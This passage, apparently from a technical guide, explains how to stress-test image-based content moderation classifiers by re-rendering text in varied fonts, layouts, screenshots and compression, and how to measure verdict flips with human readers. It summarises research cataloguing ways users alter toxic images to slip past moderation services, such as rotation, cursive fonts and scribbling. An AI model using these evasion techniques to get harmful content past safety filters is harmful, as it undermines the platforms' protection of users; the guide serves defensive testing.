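Most tests need both methods, applied in the order a real image would go through the changes. For example, a phone renders a chat, the user crops the screenshot, and an app shrinks and recompresses it. Recompressing the image before shrinking it gives a different picture, because shrinking smooths away some of the compression damage. The tester should record the order along with the settings.

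### The main kinds of change

Characters can vary in font, size, weight and colour. A set with one or two fonts of each kind is more useful than six fonts that look alike. In Liu and colleagues' trials, Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria gave similar results, but a brush-script font cut one model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 68.5% to 64.5%. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports significant differences from its default font in 15 of 20 comparisons for handwriting and 11 of 20 for monospaced type. By contrast, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpticalRec*, report that a shopping recommender that reads product details from pictures is robust to font, colour and layout.

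Colour needs more care. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) reports that recolouring just the few words that carry sentiment biased models' judgements of a text's sentiment. Unlike a new colour scheme for all the text, recolouring one word adds emphasis, which may change the meaning. People also may not be able to read pale text on a pale background. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), a study of how models perceive typography, used only backgrounds with a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 against the text. The ratio compares the brightness of the two colours and runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white.

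Layout covers line width, alignment, spacing, columns and the position of a caption. Changing it can alter the reading order and therefore the meaning. If a tester splits "The picnic starts at noon. Bring a coat." into two narrow columns, OCR software that reads straight across may mix the sentences. This is a real fault as long as people can easily tell which column to read first.

Whole-image changes, such as converting to greyscale, adjusting brightness, cropping, rotating and resizing, work on photographs as well as text. Cropping is the most likely to change the meaning, since it can remove a word or a heading that condemns the content.

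As people share a picture, it also picks up additions such as a border, a caption bar, an app's buttons or a row of emoji. These may add content. A plain border belongs in a test where the verdict should stay the same, but a laughing emoji beside a news photograph doesn't, because it adds a comment on the news.

Capture effects come from scanners, cameras and file formats. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced them physically in *Real5-OmniDocBench*. They captured each of the 1,355 pages of a document-reading benchmark in five ways: scanned, bent or crumpled, photographed from a screen, photographed in difficult light, and photographed at an angle. Each of the 6,775 images kept the transcript of its digital original, so the researchers could attribute a drop in accuracy to one condition. They inspected every image three times and recaptured unreadable pages, but left in ordinary softness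 and moiré, the ripple pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen.

PP-StructureV3, a conventional OCR pipeline, scored 85 out of 100 on the scans but 38 on the pages photographed at an angle. The multimodal model Gemini-3 Pro scored 89 on both. These scores measure transcription, not moderation verdicts, but an operator whose text classifier relies on OCR should test tilted photographs early.

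*Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) describes a second team that folded, photographed and re-shot the same benchmark. Physical capture is laborious, so most testers will simulate tilt and glare in software. They can check the simulation by photographing a few dozen renderings and comparing the verdicts on the photographs with those on the simulated versions.

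### Screenshots

Screenshots of the same post differ mainly because people's devices and settings differ. If the tester has the web page, an automated browser can reproduce many of these differences. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) opened saved web pages and took each screenshot in four versions: unchanged, restyled, at 70% zoom and with smaller text. They kept an item only if all four versions passed a manual check, so every comparison used the same items.

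They then asked three models to find a particular button or field. Zooming out changed whether the model found the target in 15.5% of 4,680 paired trials, and restyling did so in 14.9%. The result shows that ordinary display settings can change a model's output, although the task was not moderation. Restyling also shuffled the order of the buttons, so the 14.9% doesn't isolate the effect of colours and shapes. A moderation test should change the theme and the arrangement separately.

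Window width can also change which words are visible, as well as where lines break. Many pages hide a sidebar when the window narrows, and some cut a long post after a few lines and add a "read more" link. If the cut removes the prohibited words, allowing the screenshot is the correct verdict. The tester should compare the words visible in each version with those in the seed item before sending anything to the classifier.

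To vary the language, the tester translates the interface but not the message. German labels tend to be longer than English ones and may push text onto another line, while an Arabic interface usually runs from right to left. Some labels, such as "Forwarded" or "False information", add meaning to the message, so they need exact translations. The sender's name and the time should stay fixed for the same reason.

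Renderings can also include the clutter that appears on phone screens. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 42 kinds of interface disturbance for testing software agents that operate websites and apps. Those for phones include overlays, promotions, enlarged system text, a rotated screen, incoming calls, notifications and an open keyboard. The researchers created the disturbances by editing the code of the page or app, then checked by hand that each one appeared reliably and left the task workable. Someone testing moderation can reuse the list, as long as the notification's words are neutral and nothing covers the message.

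### Documents

A page break can separate words that belong together. If "The picnic starts at" ends one page and "noon" begins the next, a classifier that judges pages one at a time never receives the whole sentence. A heading that condemns a quotation may also end up on the page before it. The tester should vary the position of the breaks and record whether the service judges single pages or the whole file.

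Scans vary in slant, shadow, staple marks and the curve of a bound book. Cui and colleagues printed and scanned the same page repeatedly to imitate cheap equipment.

Converting a PDF to images requires choosing a resolution, usually in dots per inch (DPI). An A4 page measures about 1191 × 1684 pixels at 144 DPI and 2480 × 3508 at 300. Higher resolution does not always improve accuracy. In *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which tests models on finding inconsistencies in scientific papers, increasing the resolution from 144 to 300 DPI lowered one model's accuracy from 57.3% to 51.9% and raised another's from 69.5% to 70.6%. *PULSAR* (2026), which describes a company's document-search system, reports that unreadable pages caused fewer errors as resolution rose from 150 DPI, and none at 500.

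The service's resizing may explain part of the disagreement. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) used almost the same number of input tokens per question at 144, 180 and 216 DPI, because the service discarded the extra pixels. Accuracy was about two points lower at the higher settings, but the paper treats differences below about three points on that benchmark as noise, so the token count is stronger evidence. Anthropic's resizing rule for its standard tier also shrinks an A4 page to the same size whether it starts at 144 or 300 DPI, so comparing those two resolutions mostly tests how the software shrinks the page.

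*SynthDocBench* (2026) notes that a higher DPI makes larger files, which may exceed a per-image size limit and trigger compression. In the Sonnet experiments, the researchers' software stitched and shrank pages of very long files without warning, and some requests failed. When they sent whole PDFs, the failure rate rose from 8% for documents of 50 to 75 pages to 68% for those of 125 to 150. A failed request gives no verdict, so a tester who records it as "allowed" can report a flip that never happened.

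### OASIS and its 21 rules

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) extended MTTM, their text-moderation test, to pictures of text in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, and called the new tool OASIS. They collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. Three annotators judged whether each image was toxic and whether someone had altered it on purpose to get past moderation. By majority vote, 240 images met both criteria.

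The researchers drew up 21 rules from those 240 images. Five change characters, for instance their font or colour. Seven rearrange the text, for instance into a vertical line or a circle. Nine change the whole picture, for instance by blurring it, rotating it or adding a watermark. The evidence for the rules is uneven. Scribbling appeared in 46.3% of the images, but seven rules appeared in only one image each (0.4%). The researchers deliberately left innocent alterations out of the sample, so the rules don't include dark mode or ordinary recompression.

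The researchers took their seed items, English and Chinese sentences, from six public datasets of abuse, spam and pornographic text, and kept only those the software under test flagged. They drew each sentence as an image under one rule and counted an error whenever the software allowed the result. They tested services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as available on 1 March 2023. For abuse, they also tested an OCR pipeline that passed the output of the free program Tesseract to the text classifier HateXplain.

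Error rates ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the rule and the service. With abusive sentences, one service missed none of the rotated images and another missed all of them. With a cursive font, the five services missed between 2% and 30% of the images, and the OCR pipeline missed all of them. Combining rules didn't always raise the error rate. One service missed 58% of the abusive images with several alterations, although each of three rules applied alone made it miss every image.

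Some of these errors may have little to do with the rules. The seed items were typed sentences and the test items were pictures, but the published results include no row for a plain picture in ordinary type. The OCR pipeline missed at least 44% of the images under every rule, and nobody can tell how many it would have missed without any alteration. The researchers found that the commercial services caught 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful images from the web, which shows that the services worked in general, but those images did not contain the seed sentences. Testing a plain rendering of each seed item would have settled the question with little extra work.

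To check the test images, the researchers made ten with each rule and showed all 210 to 20 crowd workers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the workers' ratings averaged 4.46 for whether an image was toxic and 4.05 for whether a real user might alter an image that way. Agreement among the workers was high, at 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

OASIS assumes that all 21 rules preserve meaning, but these averages can't establish that. If every worker had given the ten images from one rule the lowest possible toxicity score, the overall average would still be 4.46 if the other 20 rules averaged 4.63. The paper gives no scores for individual rules. The workers also judged whether an image was toxic, not whether it still expressed the original sentence.

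Several of the 21 rules may change the content's meaning or make it hard to read. The researchers concede that people find mirrored text hard to understand and may need to flip the picture back. Another rule reverses the order of the words, which turns "Anna invited Ben" into "Ben invited Anna". Striking out a sentence may withdraw it, and shrinking its key word far enough makes that word unreadable for most people. Scribbling across the text, unlike scribbling in the margin, may hide it. A tester can still use the rules as a list of candidates and decide for each seed item whether the verdict should stay the same.

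The same group's *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) describes a tool that merges inputs, such as a sentence and a picture, into a new item that is toxic in combination. Its error rate is not a flip rate, because the merged item has a meaning that neither input had alone.

### AugLy

Testers don't have to write every transformation themselves. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) describes a free library from Meta with over 100 transformations for images, text, audio and video, 34 of them for images, modelled on what people do to material online. AugLy can put a picture inside a social-media interface, so that it looks like a screenshot of a post, or add a meme-style caption bar. Some larger libraries offer more transformations, but the three that the researchers compared with AugLy could not place text, emoji or a screenshot frame over an image.

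It can also calculate a strength score for each change and save a record of what it did, so a tester can later sort flips by the type and strength of the change or rebuild an image that caused a flip. The score describes the operation, not the legibility of the result, and a mild blur can make small print unreadable while leaving a headline clear.

Papakipos and Bitton used the library to test three image classifiers on 250 pictures, with changes that were very noticeable but left the subject recognisable. The newest classifier lost little accuracy under most changes but more under blur and random noise, which its training had not included.

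Even a library based on real behaviour has gaps. Papadakis and Addicam (2021), in *Producing augmentation-invariant embeddings from real-life imagery*, used all of AugLy's image transformations in a competition to recognise altered copies of pictures. The organisers had used AugLy to build the dataset, but when Papadakis and Addicam looked through the images, they found three kinds of colour change that the library lacked and wrote their own versions. An operator should look through a sample of its own uploads before settling on a list of transformations.

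Some of AugLy's functions also do not belong under "must stay". Its text and emoji overlays can add a message, and its horizontal flip mirrors any writing in the picture.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Suppose a tester uses six fonts, four sizes, five colour schemes, four layouts, three resolutions and three compression levels. Together they give 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 renderings of one seed item, or 864,000 images for 200 seed items. Testing every image finds every fault within these combinations, but most testers will have to choose a smaller set.

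The simplest way to limit the number of images is to start from one ordinary rendering and change one thing at a time, which takes 20 images (the original and 19 variations). If the verdict flips, the tester knows which change caused it. But this design misses any fault that appears only when two things change at once, such as a script font that the classifier can read in black but not in grey.

A *pairwise* design includes every pair of settings at least once. It needs at least 30 renderings here, because there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of font and colour scheme and each rendering contains only one of them. Thirty are also enough. Number the settings of each kind from 0. For each of the first five fonts i and each colour scheme j, choose

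- size i + j
- layout i + 2j
- resolution i + 3j
- compression i + 4j

and in each case keep only the remainder after dividing by 5. If the remainder is higher than the last available setting, use any setting of that kind. Font 2 with colour scheme 3, for example, gets size 0, layout 3 and resolution 1, and a free choice of compression because its remainder is 4. This gives 25 renderings. Five more pair the sixth font with each colour scheme while running through all the sizes, layouts, resolutions and compression levels.

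In a random design, the tester draws combinations at random. The table shows how many pairs of font and colour, and how many triples of font, colour and layout, each design includes. The figures for random designs are averages.

| Design | Renderings per seed item | Font–colour pairs, of 30 | Font–colour–layout triples, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4,320 | 30 | 120 |
| One change at a time | 20 | 10 | 13 |
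| Pairwise | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random | 30 | about 19 | about 27 |
| Random | 300 | about 30 | about 110 |

Pairwise testing needs the fewest renderings to look for faults that depend on two settings, but it includes only a quarter of the triples. Random draws are better for estimating how often the verdict flips across the grid, because every combination has the same chance of selection. The share of flips in a pairwise set is harder to interpret, since the tester chose the combinations for coverage. A sensible plan is to run the 30 pairwise renderings on every seed item, add a random sample, and report the two results separately. If a pairwise rendering flips the verdict, the tester can undo its changes one by one to find the cause.

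Drawing every setting with equal probability doesn't reflect what people post, however. Most screenshots use an app's standard font, and few use brush script. An operator who wants to know how many real posts are affected should draw each setting as often as it appears in a sample of uploads.

Before looking at any verdict, the tester should remove renderings that nobody can read, which might include the smallest type at the lowest resolution and heaviest compression. Removing a rendering from a pairwise set can leave some pairs of settings untested, so the tester has to find legible replacements that contain those pairs. If a pair is illegible in every combination, the test report should list it as excluded.

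### Using harmless text

Testers can do most of the preparation with harmless text, which limits how much abuse they see while building and checking thousands of images. The software that draws text works the same way whatever the sentence means, so they can look for missing characters, bad line breaks and illegible settings with "The picnic starts at noon". Wang and colleagues illustrated their rules with "This is a toxic sentence". The stand-in should match the real item in length, alphabet and punctuation, because a shorter sentence wraps differently.

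If a multimodal model takes its policy from the prompt, harmless text can also test whether it misses violations. The tester can supply the imaginary rule against picnics as the policy and measure how often the verdict changes across renderings of picnic announcements. This reveals problems with reading or layout without any abusive material, but not how the model treats real slurs or threats, which its training may have taught it to handle differently. A service with fixed categories can't be given the picnic rule, so testing whether it misses violations eventually requires prohibited items.

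Once people have checked the layouts with stand-in text, software can insert the prohibited sentences, send the images to the classifier and store only the verdicts, so most of the staff need not see the sentences. People will still have to look at a small sample, because a word in the real sentence may break or overlap where the stand-in did not. Wang and colleagues warned their researchers and annotators at every stage, let them withdraw at any time, and offered counselling afterwards.

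Harmless controls are permitted items that go through the same transformations as the prohibited ones, and they are used to detect false alarms. OASIS used only toxic seed items, so a classifier that flagged every blurred picture would have scored a 0% error rate on blur. Suppose a classifier flags 95 of 100 prohibited items in both light and dark mode, but the number of permitted items it flags rises from 2 out of 100 in light mode to 40 in dark mode. A test with only prohibited items would show the same detection rate in both modes and miss the rise in false alarms.

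The best controls closely resemble the prohibited items. Under the picnic rule, "The meeting starts at noon" has nearly the same words and length as the announcement, and "The picnic was cancelled" shares its key word. A picture of a mountain would be a weaker control, because a classifier could allow it in every rendering without reading any text.

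## Checking that people can still read the same content

Alecci and colleagues took 912 pornographic images that OpenAI's omni-moderation had flagged and added increasing amounts of random noise to them. The service allowed every image at some noise level. We can conclude little from this 100% rate, because enough noise turns any picture into static, which the service should allow. Some of the images were probably still recognisable when the verdict changed, but the rate doesn't show how many. To find out, a tester has to ask people what they see in the noisy images, without telling them what is there.

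### Running the reading test

Readers need to know the language and script but not which words to expect, because someone who expects "picnic" can see it in a smudge. For the same reason, nobody should read two renderings of one seed item. Thirty renderings with five readings each therefore require 150 readers per seed item, although each reader can also read one rendering of every other seed item. Paid online readers need screening. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to judge words with altered letters. The team mixed in examples it had already labelled and removed anyone who got fewer than 70% of those right, and 686 people failed the first such check.

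Testers should use the kind of screen on which users would see the content, often a phone, and record the device and the size of the image. Size can affect which words are legible. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), ten people viewed images that each contained two overlapping texts. They transcribed both texts exactly in 96% of the images at 512 × 512 pixels, but could read only one of the two at 64 × 64.

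Letting people take part at home seems to have little effect on how well their ratings agree. In *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images* (Brenner and Sablatnig, 2021), 20 specialists rated the legibility of damaged manuscripts, seven in a laboratory and 13 online. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 in the laboratory and 0.66 online, a difference within the margin of error.

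İncidelen and colleagues set no time limit. Without one, a reader may decipher text that nobody scrolling through a feed would bother to work out. Brenner and Sablatnig's specialists pointed out that a score for how much is readable leaves out the effort of reading it. A generous limit, say 30 seconds for a short caption, would exclude the worst cases, and the recorded times would show which of the rest were hard to read.

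Readers should be free to enlarge the image and turn the phone, since users can do both. Brenner and Sablatnig fixed the magnification to keep conditions equal, and their specialists objected that they normally vary scale, brightness and contrast to decipher a text. Few users edit the contrast of a meme, so a moderation test can leave out contrast adjustment. If the software logs zooming and turning, the tester can report separately on renderings that nobody read without zooming or turning.

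Readers should write down the words they see instead of rating how legible the words are. Seth and colleagues give the example of "man" altered to look like "ban", which a reader who has never seen the original finds perfectly legible. The crowd workers who checked the OASIS images rated toxicity, and such a rating can miss the same error. İncidelen and colleagues told their readers not to guess and to leave the answer blank if they could read nothing. For a meme, readers should also describe the picture and explain what the picture and words mean together, because someone can copy a caption correctly without understanding the joke.

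The tester then compares each transcript with the seed item, ignoring capitals and spacing. A transcript with a slip such as "pinic" for "picnic" can pass, but one with a wrong name or time, or a missing "not", fails. The tester should list these critical words beforehand.

One reader per rendering isn't enough. In Brenner and Sablatnig's study, the reliability of a single person's ratings was 0.67, against 0.98 for the average of all 20. The usual formula for averaging raters gives about 0.91 for five people. A workable rule is to accept a rendering if at least four of five readers transcribe it correctly.

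### Thirty renderings, five readers each

Suppose a tester makes the 30 pairwise renderings of "The picnic starts at noon" and the classifier, under the imaginary policy against picnics, flips on eight of them. Five people read each rendering, with these results:

| Correct transcripts | Renderings | Flips among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer | 3 | 3 |

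The four-of-five rule keeps 24 renderings and discards six. Three of the six are in the smallest type with the heaviest compression, and most readers left them blank. The other three are in pale brush script, and two of the five readers wrote "moon". The flip rate is 3/24, or 12.5%.

A three-of-five rule would readmit the brush script and raise the flip rate to 5/27, or 18.5%. With no check, the rate would be 8/30, or 26.7%. The classifier is the same in each case, so readers need to know the reading rule to interpret a published flip rate.

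A looser rule also lets in more renderings by luck. If half of all people can read a rendering, it has a 19% chance of passing the four-of-five rule and a 50% chance of passing the three-of-five rule. Requiring all five readers to succeed would discard four renderings here that most people can read, and a classifier is likely to fail on images that are hard to read but still readable. Even the four-of-five rule has about an 8% chance of rejecting a rendering that 90% of people can read. The tester can send borderline renderings to five more readers if the rule for doing so is set before anyone looks at the verdicts.

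### Readers who differ

A colour-blind reader may not see red letters on green, and an older reader may have to enlarge print that a teenager reads at a glance. The panel should therefore resemble the platform's users, and readers should have on any glasses they usually wear.

Knowledge of the script matters more for transcribing than for rating. None of Brenner and Sablatnig's specialists knew Armenian or Georgian, yet they could rate manuscripts in both. Across all the languages, each step up a four-level scale of language knowledge raised a specialist's rating by only 0.05 on a scale that ran up to 5. But a person who can see that Georgian letters are crisp may be unable to copy them and may not notice that one letter has turned into another, so the test needs readers who know each language.

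People can transcribe a coded term correctly without understanding it. If a group of friends calls a picnic "blanket day", an outsider can transcribe "Blanket day starts at noon" without knowing that it announces a picnic. Accurate transcription is still good enough for a test in which the verdict must stay the same, because the seed item and the rendering use the same code.

If the rendering distorts the term, however, the friends may recognise it from a few letters while outsiders cannot read it. Seth and colleagues note that legibility depends on the reader's background knowledge. With two friends and three outsiders on the panel, such a rendering fails the four-of-five rule even though its intended audience can read it. It is better to recruit five readers from each group and report the groups' results separately. If the policy is meant to stop the message from reaching the friends, their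 result should determine whether the rendering counts as readable.

### Substitutes for readers

If five people each read 30 renderings of 200 seed items, that makes 30,000 readings. Brenner and Sablatnig's specialists took a median of 12.4 seconds per image, and at that pace the readings would take about 100 hours. Many testers use software instead of human readers.

**Similarity scores.** Alecci and colleagues limited most of their transformations by MS-SSIM, or multi-scale structural similarity, which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik (2003) introduced in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*. The software compares matching patches of two images for contrast (c) and structure (s), meaning whether light and dark fall in the same places. It then halves the images and repeats the comparison, for five scales in all, and compares brightness (l) at the coarsest scale only.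 The score is

MS-SSIM = l₅^0.1333 × (c₁s₁)^0.0448 × (c₂s₂)^0.2856 × (c₃s₃)^0.3001 × (c₄s₄)^0.2363 × (c₅s₅)^0.1333

and identical images score 1. The exponents come from eight people who compared distorted pictures at a fixed viewing distance. On 344 compressed photographs, the scores correlated closely with people's ratings of quality (0.97). Even for compression the match can fail, though. *PICD* reports a contest in which the compression method that people rated best had almost the worst MS-SSIM.

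Inverted colours show how far the score can depart from legibility. For two patches x and y,

s = (σxy + C) / (σxσy + C)

where σxy is their covariance, σx and σy are their standard deviations, and C is a small constant. Inverting a patch makes the covariance equal to −σx², so s falls almost to −1. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) puts the minimum at −0.996 and points out that raising a negative number to a fractional power, as MS-SSIM does, can leave the score undefined. Blank areas lower the score too. By the formula, a plain white page and a plain black one score about 0.29, so a filter set at 0.6 would discard a mostly blank chat with inverted colours that anyone can read. Alecci and colleagues did not apply their filter to colour inversion.

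It is also easy to change what the text means while the score stays high. Suppose a screenshot of 1080 × 1920 pixels has "The picnic is" on one line and "cancelled" on the next. Adding "not" at the end of the first line reverses the meaning without moving anything else. If the word measures 60 × 30 pixels, it covers less than a thousandth of the picture, and the score stays close to 1. *TGSR* (2026), a paper on sharpening images that contain text, notes that a wrong word barely changes SSIM, the single-scale version of the score.

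MS-SSIM also assumes that the two images line up, so it is not a fair measure for text redrawn in another font or wrapped into narrower columns. In *Can You Read Me Now?* (2020), a paper on straightening photographs of documents, an unstraightened page with flat, even texture scored far higher than a properly straightened page of dense text.

**OCR read-back.** The tester can instead run OCR on each rendering and keep the rendering if the output matches the source text, which avoids the alignment problem. OCR software makes mistakes even on clean images, such as reading "rn" as "m", so the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares the OCR output for the altered image with the OCR output for the original. The score is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer string. A high score doesn't guarantee the same meaning here either. Changing "noon" to "moon"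 in the picnic sentence gives 0.96, and adding "not" to "The picnic is cancelled" gives 0.85.

Worse, the filter discards the renderings that machines fail on. Suppose the classifier in the worked example relies on OCR, and the three flips among the 24 readable renderings happened because the OCR software misread the words. A filter that uses the same software removes those three and keeps the other 21, so the tester reports a flip rate of zero.

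Seth and colleagues reduced this problem by training an OCR model on people's judgements of legibility instead of having it read the words. It reached an F1 score of 0.91. About 9% of the words it accepted were illegible to people, and it rejected about 10% of the legible ones. They tested it only on single English words with substituted characters, so anyone using such a model on screenshots would first need new human judgements.

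A second multimodal model can both read the text in an image and describe the picture, but it may fail on the same images as the model under test. İncidelen and colleagues gave their 300 images, each containing two texts, to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. People had read one of the two texts exactly in 96.3% of the full-size images. No model read that text in more than 1%, even when the prompt explained that there were two texts. A tester who used any of these models to check that text would have rejected almost every image as illegible. When pressed for a second text, the models often produced one that had nothing to do with the image. The study covers only one style of image, in English, so it shows that models can fail on the same images but not how often this happens.

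Models can also recognise images that people can't. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the best models outperformed people on heavily noised photographs. A model used to filter out unreadable renderings could therefore accept one that no user would recognise.

Testers can still use OCR software to sort renderings. If it returns the exact words, the tester can accept the rendering provisionally and have people read a random sample of the accepted renderings. People should read every rendering that the software fails to read.

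### Limits based on what people tolerate

Another way to save readings is to measure once how much change people tolerate and use the result as a limit for later tests. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) did this for machine vision in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Its principle is that a change which doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the machine's.

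They measure the change in the picture and not the setting that produced it, because the same increase in brightness can rescue a dark photograph and wash out a pale one. Their measure is

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They set Δv to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and a value of 1 means that nothing survives.

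About 2,000 people recruited online saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and answered whether each one showed a car. The experiment tested eight transformations, including blur, JPEG compression and artificial frost. For each transformation, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image. They sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point at which people's performance fell significantly. With frost, people stayed accurate up to a Δv of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those on the originals up to 0.91. With random colour changes, both limits were 0.48.

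Each limit becomes a requirement. Frost up to 0.84 must not reduce a model's accuracy. With frost up to 0.91, the model must keep the label it gave the original image as often as it does for barely altered images. The second requirement can be checked without correct labels, so it works like a must-stay relation whose range people have set.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of the shortfalls were tiny. Under random noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop smaller than its standard error. Another model clearly failed, with accuracy falling from 99.36% to 91.33% when the researchers changed the contrast of low-resolution pictures.

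A moderation team can't copy these limits directly. On the low-resolution pictures, the limit for human accuracy under frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. VIF does not cover rotation or a new layout, and spotting a car in a fifth of a second is a different task from reading a caption. The team would have to repeat the experiment with its own screenshots and ask participants for transcripts.

Shen and colleagues' larger study, with 7,718 people and 14 kinds of image damage, suggests how to do that with fewer readings. People's accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply beyond a turning point, so most of the readings should be of renderings near that point. Four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, as did five kinds of blur, so one reading experiment could set the limit for each group. The classifier still needs testing on every kind, because most of the models in the study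 performed better with one type of noise than with another that had the same effect on people.

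## Measuring how often the verdict changes

Suppose a classifier flags 200 prohibited items, and the tester makes 20 renderings of each that people can read and that should get the same verdict. If the classifier allows 240 of the 4,000 renderings, the flip rate is 240/4,000, or 6%. This rate doesn't show whether a few items flipped in every rendering or most items flipped once or twice. Some of the verdicts might also have changed if the tester had sent the same file again.

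### Flips in both directions

For items that the classifier flags at the start, the flip rate is

F = #{(x, T): f(x) = flagged and f(T(x)) = allowed} / #{(x, T): f(x) = flagged}

where # counts pairs of a seed item x and a transformation T. Swapping "flagged" and "allowed" gives the rate for the other direction. The tester should calculate both rates, and do so separately for prohibited and permitted items. On a prohibited item, a flip from flagged to allowed is a missed violation. On a permitted item, the same flip corrects a false alarm.

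Comparing overall accuracy before and after a change can miss changed verdicts, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three language models 150 requests that called for a software tool, and ran each of four harmless rewordings five times. One model got 81.7% right with one wording and 81.9% with another. The published spread implies that 13 of the 750 matched results differed between the two wordings, with six right only under the first and seven right only under the second.

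### Average and worst case

The worst-case flip rate counts items instead of renderings:

W = #{x: f(T(x)) ≠ f(x) for at least one T in A} / #{x}

where A is the list of tested transformations. In the example, W could be anything from 6% to 100%, since the 240 flips could fall on as few as 12 items or be spread over all 200. If each rendering had an independent 6% chance of flipping, the share of items with at least one flip would be 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. The table compares three patterns that each produce about 240 flips.

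| Pattern | Items that flip at least once | Chance that two renderings of one item disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Every rendering has an independent 6% chance | 71% | 11% |
| 24 items flip in half their renderings | 12% | about 6% |
| 12 items flip in every rendering | 6% | 0% |

The average describes the risk for someone who posts one ordinary picture. The worst case is closer to the risk from someone who makes 20 versions and posts whichever one the classifier allows.

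Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured both the average and the worst-case flip rate for photographs that they shifted by a few pixels, as if the camera had turned slightly. Their "consistency" is the probability that a random shift leaves the label unchanged, and their "adversarial robustness" is the share of photographs that keep their label under every allowed shift. Subtracting consistency from 100% gives the average flip rate, and subtracting adversarial robustness gives the worst-case rate. For the image model OpenCLIP, shifts of one pixel gave an average flip rate of 5.6% and a worst-case rate of 14.6%. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the average rose to 9.5% and the worst case to 34.8%, because there were many more shifts to choose from.

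A worst-case rate means little without the number of renderings. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made 15 random, slight changes of exposure to each picture in a set of illustrated science questions, and counted a picture if the model's answer changed at least once. The rate was 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those rates would correspond to 0.7% and 1.6% of renderings if flips were independent, but to 9.6% and 21.7% if the same pictures flipped in every rendering.

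Readers also have to check how each paper defines its terms. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "flip rate" for the share of items whose verdicts are not all the same, which is a worst-case rate. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) compares two randomly shifted copies with each other rather than with the original. By that measure, a classifier that allowed all 20 renderings of 12 flagged items would be perfectly consistent, as the last row of the table shows.

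### Changes in score and the smallest change that flips a verdict

If the service returns scores, the tester can calculate the change for each rendering:

Δ = s(T(x)) − s(x)

A rise of 0.2 and a fall of 0.2 average to zero, so the tester should report the average size of the changes, ignoring sign, as well as the average with signs kept. A change near either end of the scale can also matter more than an equal change near the middle. A fall from 0.98 to 0.95 and a fall from 0.52 to 0.49 are both 0.03, but if the scores are probabilities, the first raises the chance that the item is permitted from 2% to 5%. Converting the scores to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), accounts for this by making the first fall 0.95 and the second 0.12, although only the second crosses a threshold of 0.50.

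A small change in scores near the threshold can change many verdicts. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce harmful output. The detector caught 92% of harmful inputs with a threshold of 0.45 and 69% with a threshold of 0.50. With the threshold at 0.45, a fall of 0.05 in every score would therefore make the detector miss a quarter of the harmful inputs it had caught.

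For changes that vary in strength, such as blur, the tester can look for the smallest strength ε that flips the verdict:

ε\*(x) = min{ε: f(T_ε(x)) ≠ f(x)}

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) averages a similar quantity, the size of the smallest change that moves a picture into another class, and compares it with the amount of random noise a classifier withstands. A moderation test should increase the strength of a change only until people can no longer read the content. It should include every level up to that point, because a verdict may flip at level 2 and flip back at level 3.

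Items that never flip have no ε\*, and leaving them out can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose classifier A flips on 30 of 200 items, at a median blur level of 2 out of 5, and classifier B flips on 150, at a median level of 4. The medians make A look more fragile, although 85% of its verdicts stayed the same at every level and only 25% of B's did. Alecci and colleagues report the share of images that never flipped separately for this reason. A curve of the share of items that have flipped by each level shows both how many items flip and at what level.

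### Why 4,000 verdicts are not 4,000 independent results

Renderings of the same item share its words, its picture and usually its distance from the threshold. An item that scores 0.52 may flip in most renderings, while one that scores 0.98 may never flip. Once an item has flipped, another flip is more likely and so adds less information. The within-item correlation, ρ, measures how closely flips on the same item are related. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if an item's renderings either all flip or all keep the original verdict.

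With n renderings per item, the correlation multiplies the variance of the flip rate by the design effect,

1 + ρ(n − 1)

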